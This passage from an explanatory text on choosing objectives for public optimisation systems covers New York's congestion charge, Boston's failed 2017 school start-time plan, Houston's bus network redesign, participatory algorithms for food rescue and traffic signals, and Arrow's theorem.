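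The defence weakens as traffic grows. If the journey returns to 30 minutes, the newcomers gain nothing under the rule, because they could have had a 30-minute journey before and chose not to make it. Their noise, exhaust and crashes still harm other people. California's count of vehicle miles treats all extra driving as harm, while a delay formula with fixed demand leaves it out. A sound appraisal would count both the newcomers' gain and the harm they cause, which requires forecasting how many there will be. New passengers on a bus route may help existing ones if the operator adds buses in response.

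### What New York's charge changed

A charge can keep a road from filling up again, because new drivers have to pay it too. Since 5 January 2025, most car drivers entering Manhattan south of 60th Street have paid $9 a day at peak hours, and much less overnight. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the scheme, reports in *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026) that 27 million fewer vehicles entered in the first year, a fall of 11 per cent.

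Before the charge began, nobody could be sure how it would affect traffic outside the zone. Fewer people might drive into Manhattan, which would reduce traffic on the roads leading there, or drivers might go around the zone and congest other streets. In a survey that Cook and colleagues cite, 90 per cent of economists expected less congestion inside the zone, but most were uncertain about the roads just outside it. Earlier schemes had different effects, with traffic falling on unpriced roads into central London and rising on some alternative roads in Milan.

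Cook and colleagues used Google Maps data to compare New York with a weighted mix of other American cities, which stands in for New York without the charge. The first version of their paper, from March 2025, found that speeds in the zone rose by 15 per cent. The revised version, *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, puts the rise at 11 per cent and finds that many roads outside the zone also became faster. The MTA reports a rise of only 4 per cent for weekdays in the zone, but it compares 2025 with 2024 without accounting for how traffic would have changed anyway.

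A modest reduction in traffic can raise speeds substantially because speeds drop sharply once a road is nearly full. Traffic thinned by a similar amount on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel, but speeds rose by over 5 mph more on the bridge, which had been closer to that point.

The area an appraisal covers largely determines who appears to gain. In the March 2025 version, someone who drives into the zone every weekday saves 12.5 hours a year on the way in. At $9 a day for 250 days, she pays $2,250, or $180 for each hour saved. Few commuters value their time that highly, even allowing for a faster trip home. Drivers who never enter the zone pay nothing. Their trips became only about 1 per cent faster in that version, but they make so many more trips that, as Cook and colleagues conclude, their small gains dominate the total for all drivers. An appraisal that stopped at 60th Street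 would therefore miss most of the people who gain, while still counting most of those who lose.

Some places outside the zone may have ended up worse off. Average speeds on roads in the Bronx fell by 2.5 per cent in the first two months. The MTA later reported 7.4 per cent less traffic on the Cross Bronx Expressway, but that figure covers only one road and measures the number of vehicles, not their speed.

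The evidence on air quality conflicts. The MTA cites a Cornell University study that found a 22 per cent fall in fine-particle pollution in the zone. Streetsblog NYC's *How Congestion Pricing Proved the Haters Wrong and Is Changing New York* (2026) quotes the Cornell researchers as finding no sign that emissions had moved to neighbouring areas. Cook and colleagues, however, find little effect on air quality. A 22 per cent fall seems large for an 11 per cent fall in vehicles, since much of a city's fine-particle pollution does not come from traffic. *Congestion pricing is working in New York City* (Harvey, 2025) reports that the air also improved across the wider metropolitan area. The benefits may have spread, or something besides the charge may have improved the air.

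Some lorries seem to have changed their hours instead of driving round the zone. The largest pay $21.60 by day and $5.40 at night, and Streetsblog NYC reports a shift towards overnight deliveries. An objective that measured only daytime traffic would count a lorry that now comes at 2 a.m. as one that stopped coming. An objective can also omit benefits. Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, find that emergency response improved and argue that appraisals of road charges understate the benefits by leaving this out.

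The MTA expected to net more than $550 million in the first year and is using the money to support $15 billion of public transport projects, including new trains, signals and lifts. These projects help passengers, but a driver with no convenient train may pay the charge and get little in return. Drivers on low incomes get half off, but only after their first ten trips in a month. In *Distributional welfare impacts and compensatory transit strategies under NYC congestion pricing*, Ren, Ji and Chow (2025) try to identify the groups and districts that lose most, and examine how better public transport could compensate them.

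Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) object that the charge falls much harder on people who drive their own cars than on taxi and ride-hailing passengers, who pay $0.75 or $1.50 a trip. They consider this unfair and ineffective, because private cars are a minority of the traffic in the zone.

The charge will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031. Drivers changed their trips within the first year, but a year of results is not enough to show how many people will move house or change jobs because of the price.

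## How developers' values reach the public: Boston's school start times

Someone who writes an objective has to decide whether to count vehicles or people, how heavily to weigh the longest waits and where to stop counting. If the operator leaves these decisions open, whoever builds the system has to make them. This leads to a common worry, that developers' values end up governing people who had no say in choosing the developers. The argument has four premises:

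1. A public goal such as convenience or fairness fits many different objectives.
2. The software cannot run until someone settles on one of them.
3. Different objectives favour different people.
4. The people who settle on one are often the developers.

### Testing the premises

Public goals don't fully specify the objective. At the invented junction, "shorter waits" leads to plan A if the developer counts vehicles and plan B if she counts people, and "fair waits" can lead to plan B or plan C. But some of the choices left to the developer are harmless, such as choosing between two pedestrian weights that select the same plan.

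Software needs a definite objective, but people don't always choose one deliberately. A developer may keep a default setting or copy a weight from an earlier paper. Someone who squares the waiting times because squares are convenient isn't expressing a view about pedestrians. Pedestrians wait just as long whether or not the choice was deliberate, so the argument works better if it refers to developers' choices instead of their values. This distinction affects the remedy, because recruiting developers with admirable values would not fix a default that none of them had noticed.

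How much the choice of objective favours some people over others depends on scarcity. Almost any sensible objective would make use of wasted green time at traffic lights, but once no green time is wasted, the choice matters a great deal.

The weakest premise is that developers make the important choices, which has to be checked case by case. In Louisville, the contractor replaced the district's boarding times with its own, but in San José, a council memorandum committed the city to favouring buses.

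### A private claim on public roads

Gilbert and colleagues make a more specific version of the argument, about fleets of self-driving cars. Good driving could mean hitting nothing, using little fuel or arriving quickly, and a company that trains a fleet has to choose among these or combine them. Its choice affects few people if it has only a handful of cars on the road, but if its fleet covers a whole city, everyone else who drives, cycles or walks there has to adapt to that choice. The company would then largely control how the roads worked without legally owning them. Gilbert and colleagues write that training such a fleet without accountability amounts to "a proprietary claim on public infrastructure".

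Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a junction with a stop sign on every approach, where people use glances, hand signals and horns to agree on who goes first. A company can make self-driving cars easier to train by having them consider only the distance to other vehicles. A pedestrian who tries to make eye contact then gets no response, and has to learn to behave in ways the cars can detect. The city may also face pressure to change its streets to suit the cars. Gilbert and colleagues quote Andrew Ng, a board member of the self-driving company Drive.ai, who suggested asking people to be "lawful and considerate" instead of building AI that can cope with someone on a pogo stick. They compare this to the history of jaywalking, in which pedestrians largely gave up the streets to cars.

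The argument depends on one company becoming dominant before anyone sets terms. Gilbert and colleagues contrast that case with a city-run service and with several start-ups applying for access to particular districts. A city that licenses fleets could require them to respond to pedestrians. Fremont kept navigation apps from sending drivers through its neighbourhoods even though it had no licence to withdraw. But it acted only after the traffic had arrived, and Leonia's attempt failed in court. The claim is best read as a warning, since Gilbert and colleagues do not point to a city where a fleet has taken control in this way.

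A public body that commissions its own system is in a stronger position because it can insist on its own objective. Boston's school district commissioned one in 2017, but the resulting timetable lasted about two weeks.

### Why start times affect the cost of buses

The Boston school district spends more than a tenth of its budget of about $1 billion on transport. Families can choose schools well beyond their own neighbourhood, so some buses cross the whole city. Each bus carries students from only one school at a time, but it can serve several schools in a morning if they start at different times.

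Suppose three schools each fill ten buses. If they start at 7.30, 8.30 and 9.30, the same ten buses can serve all three. If they all start at 8.30, the district needs 30 buses. Suppose the 7.30 school is a high school, and the district wants its teenagers to sleep longer. If it moves to 8.30, two schools will need buses at once, so the district must either add ten buses or move the other school to 7.30, which gives that school's children an earlier start. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that Boston's school district warned of a similar tradeoff on its website.

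Staff used to plan the routes by hand. According to INFORMS's *2019 Edelman Finalist Boston Public Schools*, this took ten people more than 3,000 hours for 646 buses. The district could hardly repeat that for every timetable it might consider, so it could not tell what a change would cost. It held a competition for a better method. Dimitris Bertsimas, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), won it with two doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin.

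### How the two models work

*From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes one model for bus routes and another for school start times. Both use conventional mathematical optimisation, without reinforcement learning.

The routing model first assigns students to stops, using as few stops as possible while limiting how far each student must walk. It can also rule out stops that would make a child cross a dangerous road. Next it builds many possible trips for each school, adding one stop at a time until the bus is full or the ride gets too long. It then picks a set of trips that reaches every stop.

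It then repeats this to produce several sets of trips for each school, because the best routes for one school may be bad for the district. Suppose a school that starts at 8.30 needs either four long trips or five short ones. If buses that have just dropped off students at a 7.30 school have time for a short trip but not a long one, the four long trips need four extra buses and the five short ones need none. The model compares the sets for all schools together and chooses the combination that needs the fewest buses. In simulated districts, using two sets per school instead of one cut the number of buses by 20 per cent.

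The MIT team also allowed for traffic, for example by requiring buses to arrive 10 or 15 minutes before the bell even where unloading might take only three. The contractor in Louisville allowed five minutes.

Working out full routes for every possible timetable would take far too long. With 125 schools and ten possible times for each, the number of timetables has 126 digits. The start-time model therefore uses a proxy for bus costs, based on how well one bus could make two trips to different schools. If g is the gap between the end of one trip and the start of the next, and T is the longest useful gap, the pair scores

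−(1 − g/T)

when one bus can make both trips and g is less than T. Otherwise it scores 0. Lower is better, so with T at 40 minutes, a gap of 10 minutes scores −0.75 and a gap of 30 minutes scores −0.25.

The team found that because this proxy evaluates schools only two at a time, it tended to leave too few schools at the early and late ends of the morning, which raised the number of buses. They added a term that rewards spreading out the start times.

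The model combines bus costs with the district's other goals in a weighted sum:

weight₁ × bus costs + weight₂ × teenagers starting early + weight₃ × young children finishing late + …

The search algorithm picks a few schools at random, finds the best start times for them while keeping all other schools' times fixed, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. The team runs the search from several starting points and keeps the best result.

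### Whose goals they were

The school district supplied the goals. It began consulting families and staff in 2016, and Bertsimas and colleagues report that the results suggested four main aims: to have as many high school students as possible start after 8 a.m., to have as few elementary students as possible finish after 4 p.m., to give priority to schools with many special needs students, and to spend the money saved on buses in classrooms. The district wanted to achieve all this equitably. It also set the weights and chose the final timetable from scenarios the team computed.

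The fourth premise fails in Boston for the main goals, because public officials chose them. The MIT team still had some influence, because it explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, more than any official could examine, and somebody had to select the ones worth discussing. The paper labels the timetable that the district chose "Optimal", which obscures the fact that the result depends on a choice of weights.

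The goals themselves also left a lot open. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that teenagers start school no earlier than 8.30, but a goal that counts starts before 8 gives no credit for moving a school from 8.00 to 8.30. For equity, Bertsimas and colleagues show how the model can compare two groups of schools by adding a penalty of

(average cost for group 1 − average cost for group 2)²

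where a school's cost is a number for how bad its start time is. The penalty is zero when both groups have equally terrible times, so it is open to the levelling-down objection. It also takes a 7.15 start to be equally bad for every family at a school, whether or not the parents can choose their working hours.

The district had surveyed parents and staff, asking them to score every quarter-hour from 7.00 to 9.30 on a scale from 1 to 7, and had decided to count parents' answers twice as much as staff's. People tended to favour starts between 8.00 and 8.30, but they disagreed widely, even within a single school. Schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates. Raising the average score slightly could also require dozens of extra buses. The district concluded that the average meant little when every start time had supporters and critics at every school, and it turned to the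 broader goals.

### Savings on paper and in practice

On the district's own goals, the proposed timetable looked much better than the old one. These are projections, because no school ever used it:

| Share of students | Old timetable | Proposed timetable |
|---|---|---|
| High school students starting before 8 a.m. | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary students finishing after 4 p.m. | 33% | 15% |

The plan would have raised the share of high school students starting at 8 a.m. or later from about 26 to 94 per cent. It would also have spread the popular start times more evenly across racial groups. *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review, reports the district's own analysis. Under the old timetable, 39 per cent of white students started between 8 and 9 a.m., and they were the only racial group for whom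 this was the most common time. Under the plan, about 54 per cent of students in each major group would have started then, an increase for every group.

The new bus routes did go into use, in autumn 2017, so their savings are partly real:

| | New bus routes | New start times |
|---|---|---|
| What the models showed was possible | 120 fewer buses, saving $10–15 million | A further $12 million a year |
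| What the district achieved | 50 fewer buses, saving almost $5 million a year | Nothing |

The district removed only 50 buses in the first year to ease the transition. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. Two years in, according to The 74, the district was using around 620 buses, still well above the 530 required under the routing model.

The $12 million figure comes from *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. Bertsimas and colleagues put the savings from the start-time plan at up to $18 million, which may include some of the savings from the new routes.

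### Sixteen days in December

On 6 December 2017, the Boston School Committee unanimously approved a policy that future start times should serve the district's goals. It was the first reform of start times since 1990. The policy did not include times for individual schools, which the district announced the next day and planned to introduce the following autumn.

About 85 per cent of schools would have a new start time, with a median change of one hour. Some elementary schools would move from 9.30 to 7.15. Parents complained that small children would lose sleep, that families would have to pay for more after-school care, and that brothers and sisters would leave home at different times. For some high school families, a later finish would interfere with jobs and after-school activities.

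More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan. Some 80 people testified against it at an angry meeting of the school committee, where parents held signs with slogans such as "Families over algorithms". Five city councillors asked the committee to delay. Two civil rights groups, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice, also opposed the plan even though its timetable was more equal, arguing that poorer households would find it harder to adjust.

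The district withdrew the plan on 22 December. Bertsimas and colleagues describe this as a delay to adjust the weights and constraints, but *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* says that the district did not implement the plan.

### What the objective left out

None of the four main goals was to limit how much each school's start time changed, though Bertsimas and colleagues knew how to include this. In the appendix to their paper, they list it among the possibilities they explored with the district and explain that the model can add a penalty whenever a school's new time differs from its current one. They do not say how much weight this had in the chosen plan, but it can't have been much if 85 per cent of schools were going to change.

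Including the disruption from changing start times would have required another judgement about fairness. If disruption rises in proportion to the number of minutes, moving one school by 135 minutes, from 9.30 to 7.15, counts as much as moving four and a half schools by half an hour. If it rises with the square of the minutes, the same move counts as much as moving about 20 schools by half an hour. Squaring would penalise the extreme changes that caused most of the anger much more heavily, though the model might then make small changes at more schools.

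The goal for young children discouraged finishing after 4 p.m., but none of the four main goals discouraged starting at 7.15. Since the district wanted high schools out of the early slot and still wanted each bus to make several trips, elementary schools were the obvious ones to fill it. A school that starts at 7.15 can finish at about 1.30 p.m. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito mentions this early finish as a particular grievance and writes that the district and the researchers could have added constraints to prevent such cases.

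The main goals also leave out siblings at different schools. The model already allows penalties for pairs of schools, for instance to keep partner schools on similar times, so it could have penalised large gaps between schools that share many families. It would still have treated each school's families as a single unit, with no distinction between a parent who works nights and one who works from home.

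Adding these goals would have reduced the gains. Bertsimas and colleagues found that Boston could reduce early starts for teenagers and late finishes for young children with few or no extra buses, but they give no comparable figure for limiting change. It is therefore unclear whether a plan that limited change could have kept most of the benefits, or whether it would have been much like the old timetable.

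### Why the plan failed

Joichi Ito, then at MIT's Media Lab, had signed a newspaper article criticising the district. He changed his mind after meeting the MIT team, who showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all were white, although white families make up only about 15 per cent of the city's public school population. In his view, families who already had good start times defeated a plan that would have distributed them more equally. He thinks people would have preferred the new timetable overall if they had understood its purpose, though he doubts that privileged families would have given up their times voluntarily.

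This explains who protested most visibly and why the families who stood to gain were so quiet, but not why civil rights groups also objected. Ito considers a plan fair if it gives each group an equal share of the good start times, while the civil rights groups objected to the burden of changing. That burden can be heavier for poor families even when the new timetable is fairer than the old one. A parent with savings can pay for two extra hours of childcare, but a cleaner whose shift starts at 7 may have to give it up.

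Goodman puts more of the blame on how the district consulted people. It reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff, partly through 17 community meetings, but it did not show families how their own days might change or let them experiment with the model. People approved of more sleep for teenagers, then learned a day after the vote that their six-year-old would start school at 7.15. This explains the shock better than Ito's account does. But showing people the consequences earlier might only have made them protest sooner. Goodman admits that the change may have been unacceptable to too many families however the district explained it, and that more stability would have meant less equity.

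The Boston Education Justice Alliance, which worked with parents and students, saw a lack of respect. In the Bay State Banner, it accused the district of using equity and cost savings "as excuses" and wrote that officials had asked parents about later high school starts but not about earlier elementary starts. This is a strong objection to how the district used its consultation, because parents who welcomed later high school starts had not agreed to the earlier elementary starts that came in exchange.

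The alliance overstates its case in one respect, because the survey did ask people to rate early times and so gave officials some evidence of how unpopular they were. That is a weak defence of the district, which collected the answers and then moved on to other goals. But "excuses" suggests that the concern for equity was a pretence, which is hard to believe given the projected gains for students of every racial group.

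The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) calls the dispute "a fundamentally human conflict" that no amount of computing power could solve. The algorithm had found a timetable that met the goals, and people then had to decide whether they wanted it. This seems right but incomplete, because the political decision began earlier, when officials chose the goals and weights. If people treat only the final vote as political, they won't scrutinize the objective.

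The developers' own position is harder to determine. When the MIT team was named a finalist for a 2019 operations research award, Bertsimas said that parents find it hard to see the big picture when a change hurts their own children, according to K-12 Dive. In their paper, he and his colleagues hope that leaders will decide by "an objective standard agreed upon by the community" instead of giving in to special interests. Boston had agreed on a list of goals, but the timetable depended just as much on weights that no public meeting had settled. A parent facing a 7.15 start would hear being called a special interest as another value judgement, this time from the developers themselves.

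Bertsimas and Delarue were more modest some years later in *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations*. They offered their models as a way to work out what different policies would cost, and did not explicitly include families' preferences. They also doubted that a district with school choice would adopt a purely optimised plan as it stands.

The explanations are mostly compatible. The objective left out how much start times would change, the consultation hid that omission, and the people best able to make themselves heard had the most to lose. If the district had limited how much start times could change, the privileged families Ito describes might still have objected, but they would probably have had fewer allies.

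### The values in the old timetable

The old timetable also favoured some students over others, although signs that contrasted families with algorithms implied that it was free of the values people disliked in the new one. Bertsimas and colleagues found that elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods started later on average, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. High school students from disadvantaged families were more likely than others to start before 7.30.

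This could have happened without anyone intending it. In 1990 the district split its schools into three groups, starting at 7.30, 8.30 and 9.30, and decided that the groups would swap times every five years. Over a decade or so, each group would have taken a turn at the unpopular hours. The district never enforced the rotation, so most schools kept their 1990 times while the city changed. Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that when a district can't change its whole timetable, it may grant changes one school at a time, and the schools with the loudest and best-connected parents may benefit most.

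Keeping the old timetable amounted to ranking stability above any gain in sleep, equity or money. That can be reasonable in the short run, because families had arranged jobs and childcare around the existing times. It is harder to defend for 27 years, especially when the original policy promised that schools would take turns. The priorities behind the old timetable were also harder to challenge because nobody had written them down. The MIT model neglected stability, but that flaw was easy to find and, in principle, to correct.

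### Boston since 2017

Boston kept the computer-designed bus routes and continued working with the MIT team. In summer 2021, the district used a simplified version of a later model to compare the costs of different ways of assigning students to a special needs programme. People at the district still chose among the scenarios.

By spring 2025, the city had moved almost all of its schools to start times of 7.30, 8.30 or 9.30, the same three as in 1990. The City of Boston's *Next Steps to Build on Boston Public Schools Transportation Progress Announcement* explains that this lets most buses make three trips each morning. Punctuality is now the goal that gets the most attention. The announcement does not give the number of high schools that start at 7.30 or elementary schools that start at 9.30, so it doesn't show whether the inequality that the 2017 plan was meant to correct has shrunk.

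The district also introduced an app that tracks buses and records who rides them. If a student misses the bus for ten school days in a row without notice, staff contact the family and take the student off the route, though the family can ask for the place back. The city expected this to remove close to 1,000 students. Routes based on actual riders should be more efficient, but the rule could also remove students who still need the bus and stopped riding because it was always late.

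It is unclear how much of the reduction in buses has lasted. When school started in September 2026, the superintendent said 750 buses were on the road, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston Public Schools welcome students back for start of school year*. The same broadcaster's *Boston schools reopen Tuesday* (2026) put the number at more than 600.

San Francisco seems to have made the kind of change that Boston abandoned. Delarue and his co-authors report in *Later school start times need not blow up transportation budgets* that optimisation helped the city's schools adopt later start times and cut bus costs. This is a developer's account, but it suggests that the Boston plan failed more because of local circumstances than because of the mathematics.

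The superintendent also said that Boston's buses had ended the previous year 95 per cent on time, the level the state had asked for. If the late trips were spread evenly across buses, each bus would be late on about nine mornings in a 180-day school year. The Dorchester Reporter's *LATE BUSES, LOST TIME* (2026) found that one bus to the Curley K–8 School was late more than 150 times that year. Its students lost up to 1,933 minutes of class, about a week of school, while the district came close to its target.

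## Who chooses the objective, and by what procedure

Boston's school officials chose the main goals for their new timetable, but the plan still failed, partly because families learned what those goals meant for them only after the vote. The procedure for choosing an objective therefore matters as well as who chooses it.

### Five candidates

| Who chooses | What they know best | Whom they answer to | How they can fail |
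|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | How a formula behaves once software optimises it | Their employer and its client | They fill gaps with defaults that nobody has agreed to |
| The operator's engineers | The site, its sensors and its history | Their managers, and through them elected officials | They keep measuring what they have always measured |
| Elected bodies | The budget and the public's competing demands | Voters | They approve broad goals and leave the weights to others |
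| Users | Their own journeys | Nobody | They overlook people who don't use the service |
| A representative sample of residents | A wide range of everyday experience | Nobody | They depend on whoever briefs them, and may miss small groups |

Elected bodies have the strongest claim to decide who waits for whom, because voters can replace them. But voters judge a council on many issues at once, and hardly anyone changes their vote over a traffic signal plan. Councillors also depend on engineers and developers to tell them what a weight or limit in the objective would do.

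Users and residents can want opposite things. In Fremont, the commuters who cut through the town used its streets but lived elsewhere. A vote among users would include those commuters and leave out a resident who no longer crosses the road because of the traffic.

Choosing residents at random avoids relying on whoever turns up, but a small panel can easily miss a small group. If an operator draws 12 people at random from the 1,400 who use the invented junction each hour, there is a 41 per cent chance that none is a side-street driver. The operator can reserve seats for small groups, but must then decide which ones deserve them.

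It is probably most sensible for elected officials to decide the main trade-offs and for engineers to show them what each choice would do. How much influence everyone else has depends on the procedure. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) finds that participatory AI projects lack a shared set of principles, so an invitation to take part may mean anything from a comment form to a binding vote.

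### A board divides the bus budget

A governing board can settle a trade-off itself if someone explains it in terms the board understands. METRO, Houston's transit agency, could run buses where they would attract the most passengers, or it could give thinly populated areas some service that few people would use. In Human Transit's *Houston's reimagined network* (2015), the consultant Jarrett Walker calls these goals ridership and coverage.

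Walker first estimated that 55 to 60 per cent of the existing service was where it would be if ridership were the only goal. A group of stakeholders, including bus riders, drivers, business owners and social service agencies, then tried dividing the budget. Smart Growth America's *Houston, we have a solution* describes how each team got a map divided into cells of four square miles and points representing METRO's budget. After looking at several scenarios, METRO's board asked for a network that devoted 80 per cent of the budget to ridership. Planners designed one, and the board adopted it in February 2015.

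There was almost no extra money, so raising the share for ridership to 80 per cent meant cutting the share for coverage from 40 or 45 per cent to 20, which removed about half of the coverage service. The board and the stakeholders could see on a map where the affected people lived. Those people were furious when the plan became public, especially in shrinking neighbourhoods in the north-east, where some streets had no pavement or safe place to wait for a bus.

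NACTO's *Metro Bus Network Redesign, Houston*, published by an association of city transport agencies, reports that less than half a per cent of existing riders ended up more than a quarter of a mile from any service. According to Smart Growth America, 94 per cent could still board at their current stop. These figures are reassuring but incomplete, because cutting a route with few passengers barely changes the percentage of riders affected, and a stop can remain in use while its bus comes less often.

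Christof Spieler, a board member who helped design the network, argued in a comment on Walker's article that poorer residents often gain most from a focus on ridership, because most of them live in apartments in dense areas. That may be true of poorer residents overall, but a focus on ridership doesn't help someone in the north-east who has no car.

METRO's total boardings rose by 7.5 per cent between the first half of 2015 and the first half of 2016, according to Streetsblog USA's *A Year After Houston's Bus Network Redesign, Ridership Is Up* (2016). The aim was a 20 per cent rise after two years. Light rail, which had new lines, saw boardings rise by 14 per cent, so the total overstates the gain from the new bus routes.

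Nobody can tell from ridership figures whether 80 per cent was the right share, because the board was deciding how much ridership to give up to serve people in remote areas. Planners also still had to decide which of those areas would keep a bus. But a resident who objected could find out who had chosen 80 per cent and argue for 70, which is much easier than contesting a weight hidden in software.

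### Models that vote on food deliveries

Other procedures let the people affected write parts of the objective. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, has volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff used to choose the recipient of each donation, and a fifth of the recipients got 70 per cent of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors to design an algorithm for choosing recipients. As with buses, serving the neediest places could mean longer drives.

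The 23 participants were three members of staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. The procedure had five steps:

1. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get a donation. The recipients differed in travel time, local poverty, how recently they had received food and several other ways. Software then fitted a scoring model to the answers.
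2. Participants who wanted to could also write their own scoring rule, by giving points for each factor.
3. They looked at the decisions each model would make and picked the one closer to their beliefs. Of the 15 who got this far, ten picked the model fitted to their answers and five picked their own rule.
4. For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients. A Borda count combines the rankings: with m options, a first place earns m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and a last place nothing.
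5. A member of staff sees the 12 recipients with the most points and makes the final choice.

Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipients 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Because there were only three staff members, each had about five times as much influence as a recipient.

Lee and colleagues ran the combined models on 1,760 past donations and compared the results with what staff had done:

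| Result | Staff | Combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of donations per recipient | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance (miles) | 6.15 | 5.5 |

The models' food allocations were more equal and required shorter trips. Both improvements were possible because the existing decisions were inefficient, as with the traffic signals that became fairer without a trade-off. Staff tended to choose recipients they had recently dealt with. The comparison used old records, so recipients could not turn down donations, and the charity had not yet used the algorithm.

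The exercise also showed the staff that some volunteers cared as much about the recipients' needs as about short drives. The staff had expected short drives to matter most to volunteers. One employee suggested that the charity mainly heard from people who complained. Traffic engineers may have the same problem if they learn about a junction mostly from angry drivers.

The way the researchers asked people about their values seems to have affected the answers. One employee favoured poor districts when she wrote a scoring rule, but gave more weight to travel time when she compared pairs of options, because the pairs reminded her of daily work. She chose the model based on her comparisons because she found it more realistic. An operator that used only one of these methods could mistake the method's effect for a settled opinion.

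The people who ate the food had no vote because the charity lacked contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests. All but one of the participants were white, and the volunteers needed a car and free time. Lee and colleagues acknowledged these gaps and planned to include the organisations' clients later.

### Drivers who vote at the lights

Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, let road users change a signal's goals while it runs. They simulated a junction of two one-way roads and trained two neural networks, one to minimise stops and the other to minimise waiting time. The controller then repeats these steps every five seconds:

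1. It polls the vehicles approaching the junction, and each votes for fewer stops or shorter waits.
2. It turns the votes into weights. Under majority voting, the winning goal gets a weight of 1 and the other gets 0. Under proportional voting, each goal's weight is its share of the votes.
3. Each network rates the two possible actions, keeping the lights as they are or switching them, on a scale from 0 to 1.
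4. The controller multiplies the ratings by the weights, adds them up and takes the action with the higher score.

Suppose eight of 12 vehicles vote for fewer stops, and the networks give these ratings:

| Action | Rating for stops | Rating for waits | Score under proportional voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the lights | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Switch the lights | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Majority voting keeps the lights as they are, but proportional voting switches them because keeping them would help the majority's goal only slightly and badly damage the minority's.

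Korecki and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times at each of six levels of traffic. The network trained only to reduce stops never switched the lights, so traffic on one road waited forever. The network trained only to reduce waiting switched them constantly, which caused many stops. Both voting methods avoided these extremes, and proportional voting did better than majority voting at four of the six levels. A fixed reward that multiplied the two goals did better than voting in light traffic, but voting balanced the goals better in heavy traffic.

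The voters were simulated vehicles, not real drivers, and the researchers assigned half of them to each goal for the whole run. If every vehicle had voted for fewer stops, the controller would have followed the first network and left one road waiting forever, so voting alone does not prevent that failure. Pedestrians had no vote. The researchers chose the two goals on the ballot themselves, though they recommend choosing the list democratically too in a real system.

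Under this method, drivers are also asked to vote for what would be best for everyone, without knowing how the result will affect them. But a driver stuck at a red light has a fairly good idea how it will affect her, and may vote for whichever goal gets her a green light.

### Simulated public meetings

At a meeting, people can explain objections that they can't express on a ballot, but only some people attend. Cho and Wu (2026), in *AGORA*, cite research showing that people who take part in public meetings tend to be older, richer and more likely to own a car. Cho and Wu also describe online hearings about Greater Boston's bus network in 2022, where elected officials spoke first and residents then had a few minutes each. Most of the residents who spoke asked to keep their own bus route.

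Cho and Wu tested whether the outcome of a better-organised meeting would depend less on who came. In their experiment, the language model GPT-4.1-mini played all the residents, who were drawn from a pool of 64 invented characters with different incomes, ages and ways of travelling. Each meeting had eight residents, chosen either to be representative or to over-represent a group such as wealthy older car owners.

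In each round, a planning program proposes a bus network and other software calculates its costs and service. The characters criticise the proposal and score it from 0 to 1, and the program revises it. A plan passes if its average score is at least 0.55, no more than 20 per cent of travel demand goes unserved, and differences between groups stay within set limits. If no plan passes in eight rounds, the software returns the one that came closest to passing.

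Cho and Wu held each of eight kinds of meeting ten times on two standard test networks. Attendance made no statistically significant difference to the results. On the smaller network, with 15 stops, at least 90 per cent of meetings found a plan that passed, and the acceptance limits made the results of different meetings more alike. On the larger one, with 30 stops, 20 to 50 per cent of meetings succeeded, and the limits did not have that effect.

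These results do not show that deliberation corrects for who turns up. When Cho and Wu switched off deliberation, every kind of meeting ended with the same plan, so deliberation created the differences that the limits then reduced. Ten runs could also easily miss a moderate effect. Cho and Wu cite evidence that telling a language model to play someone from a particular group can have weak or unstable effects. If the eight characters behaved much alike, replacing some would change little.

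The meetings did not produce especially good plans either. On the smaller network, an ordinary search program with a fairness objective found a plan with lower passenger costs, lower operating costs and more direct journeys than the typical result of any kind of meeting.

An agency could use such simulations to check whether its acceptance limits can be met before it invites anyone to a real meeting. Cho and Wu also suggest using representative artificial residents where balanced attendance is impossible. This goes beyond their evidence, because they have not yet compared the artificial residents' opinions with those of real residents.

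### What Arrow and Gibbard proved

Suppose the 1,400 people at the invented junction rank plans A, B and C by their own waits. A Borda count gives plan A 1,800 points, plan B 1,600 and plan C 800. The engineers then add a plan F, which makes everybody wait one second longer than plan B does. Everyone prefers plan B to plan F, but adding F raises plan B to 3,000 points and plan A to only 2,700, so plan B now wins although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

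The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that problems of this kind are unavoidable. He studied methods that can turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. If such a method follows any preference that everyone shares, and its order for two options depends only on how people rank those two, then it must always follow the preferences of one particular person, whatever the others want.

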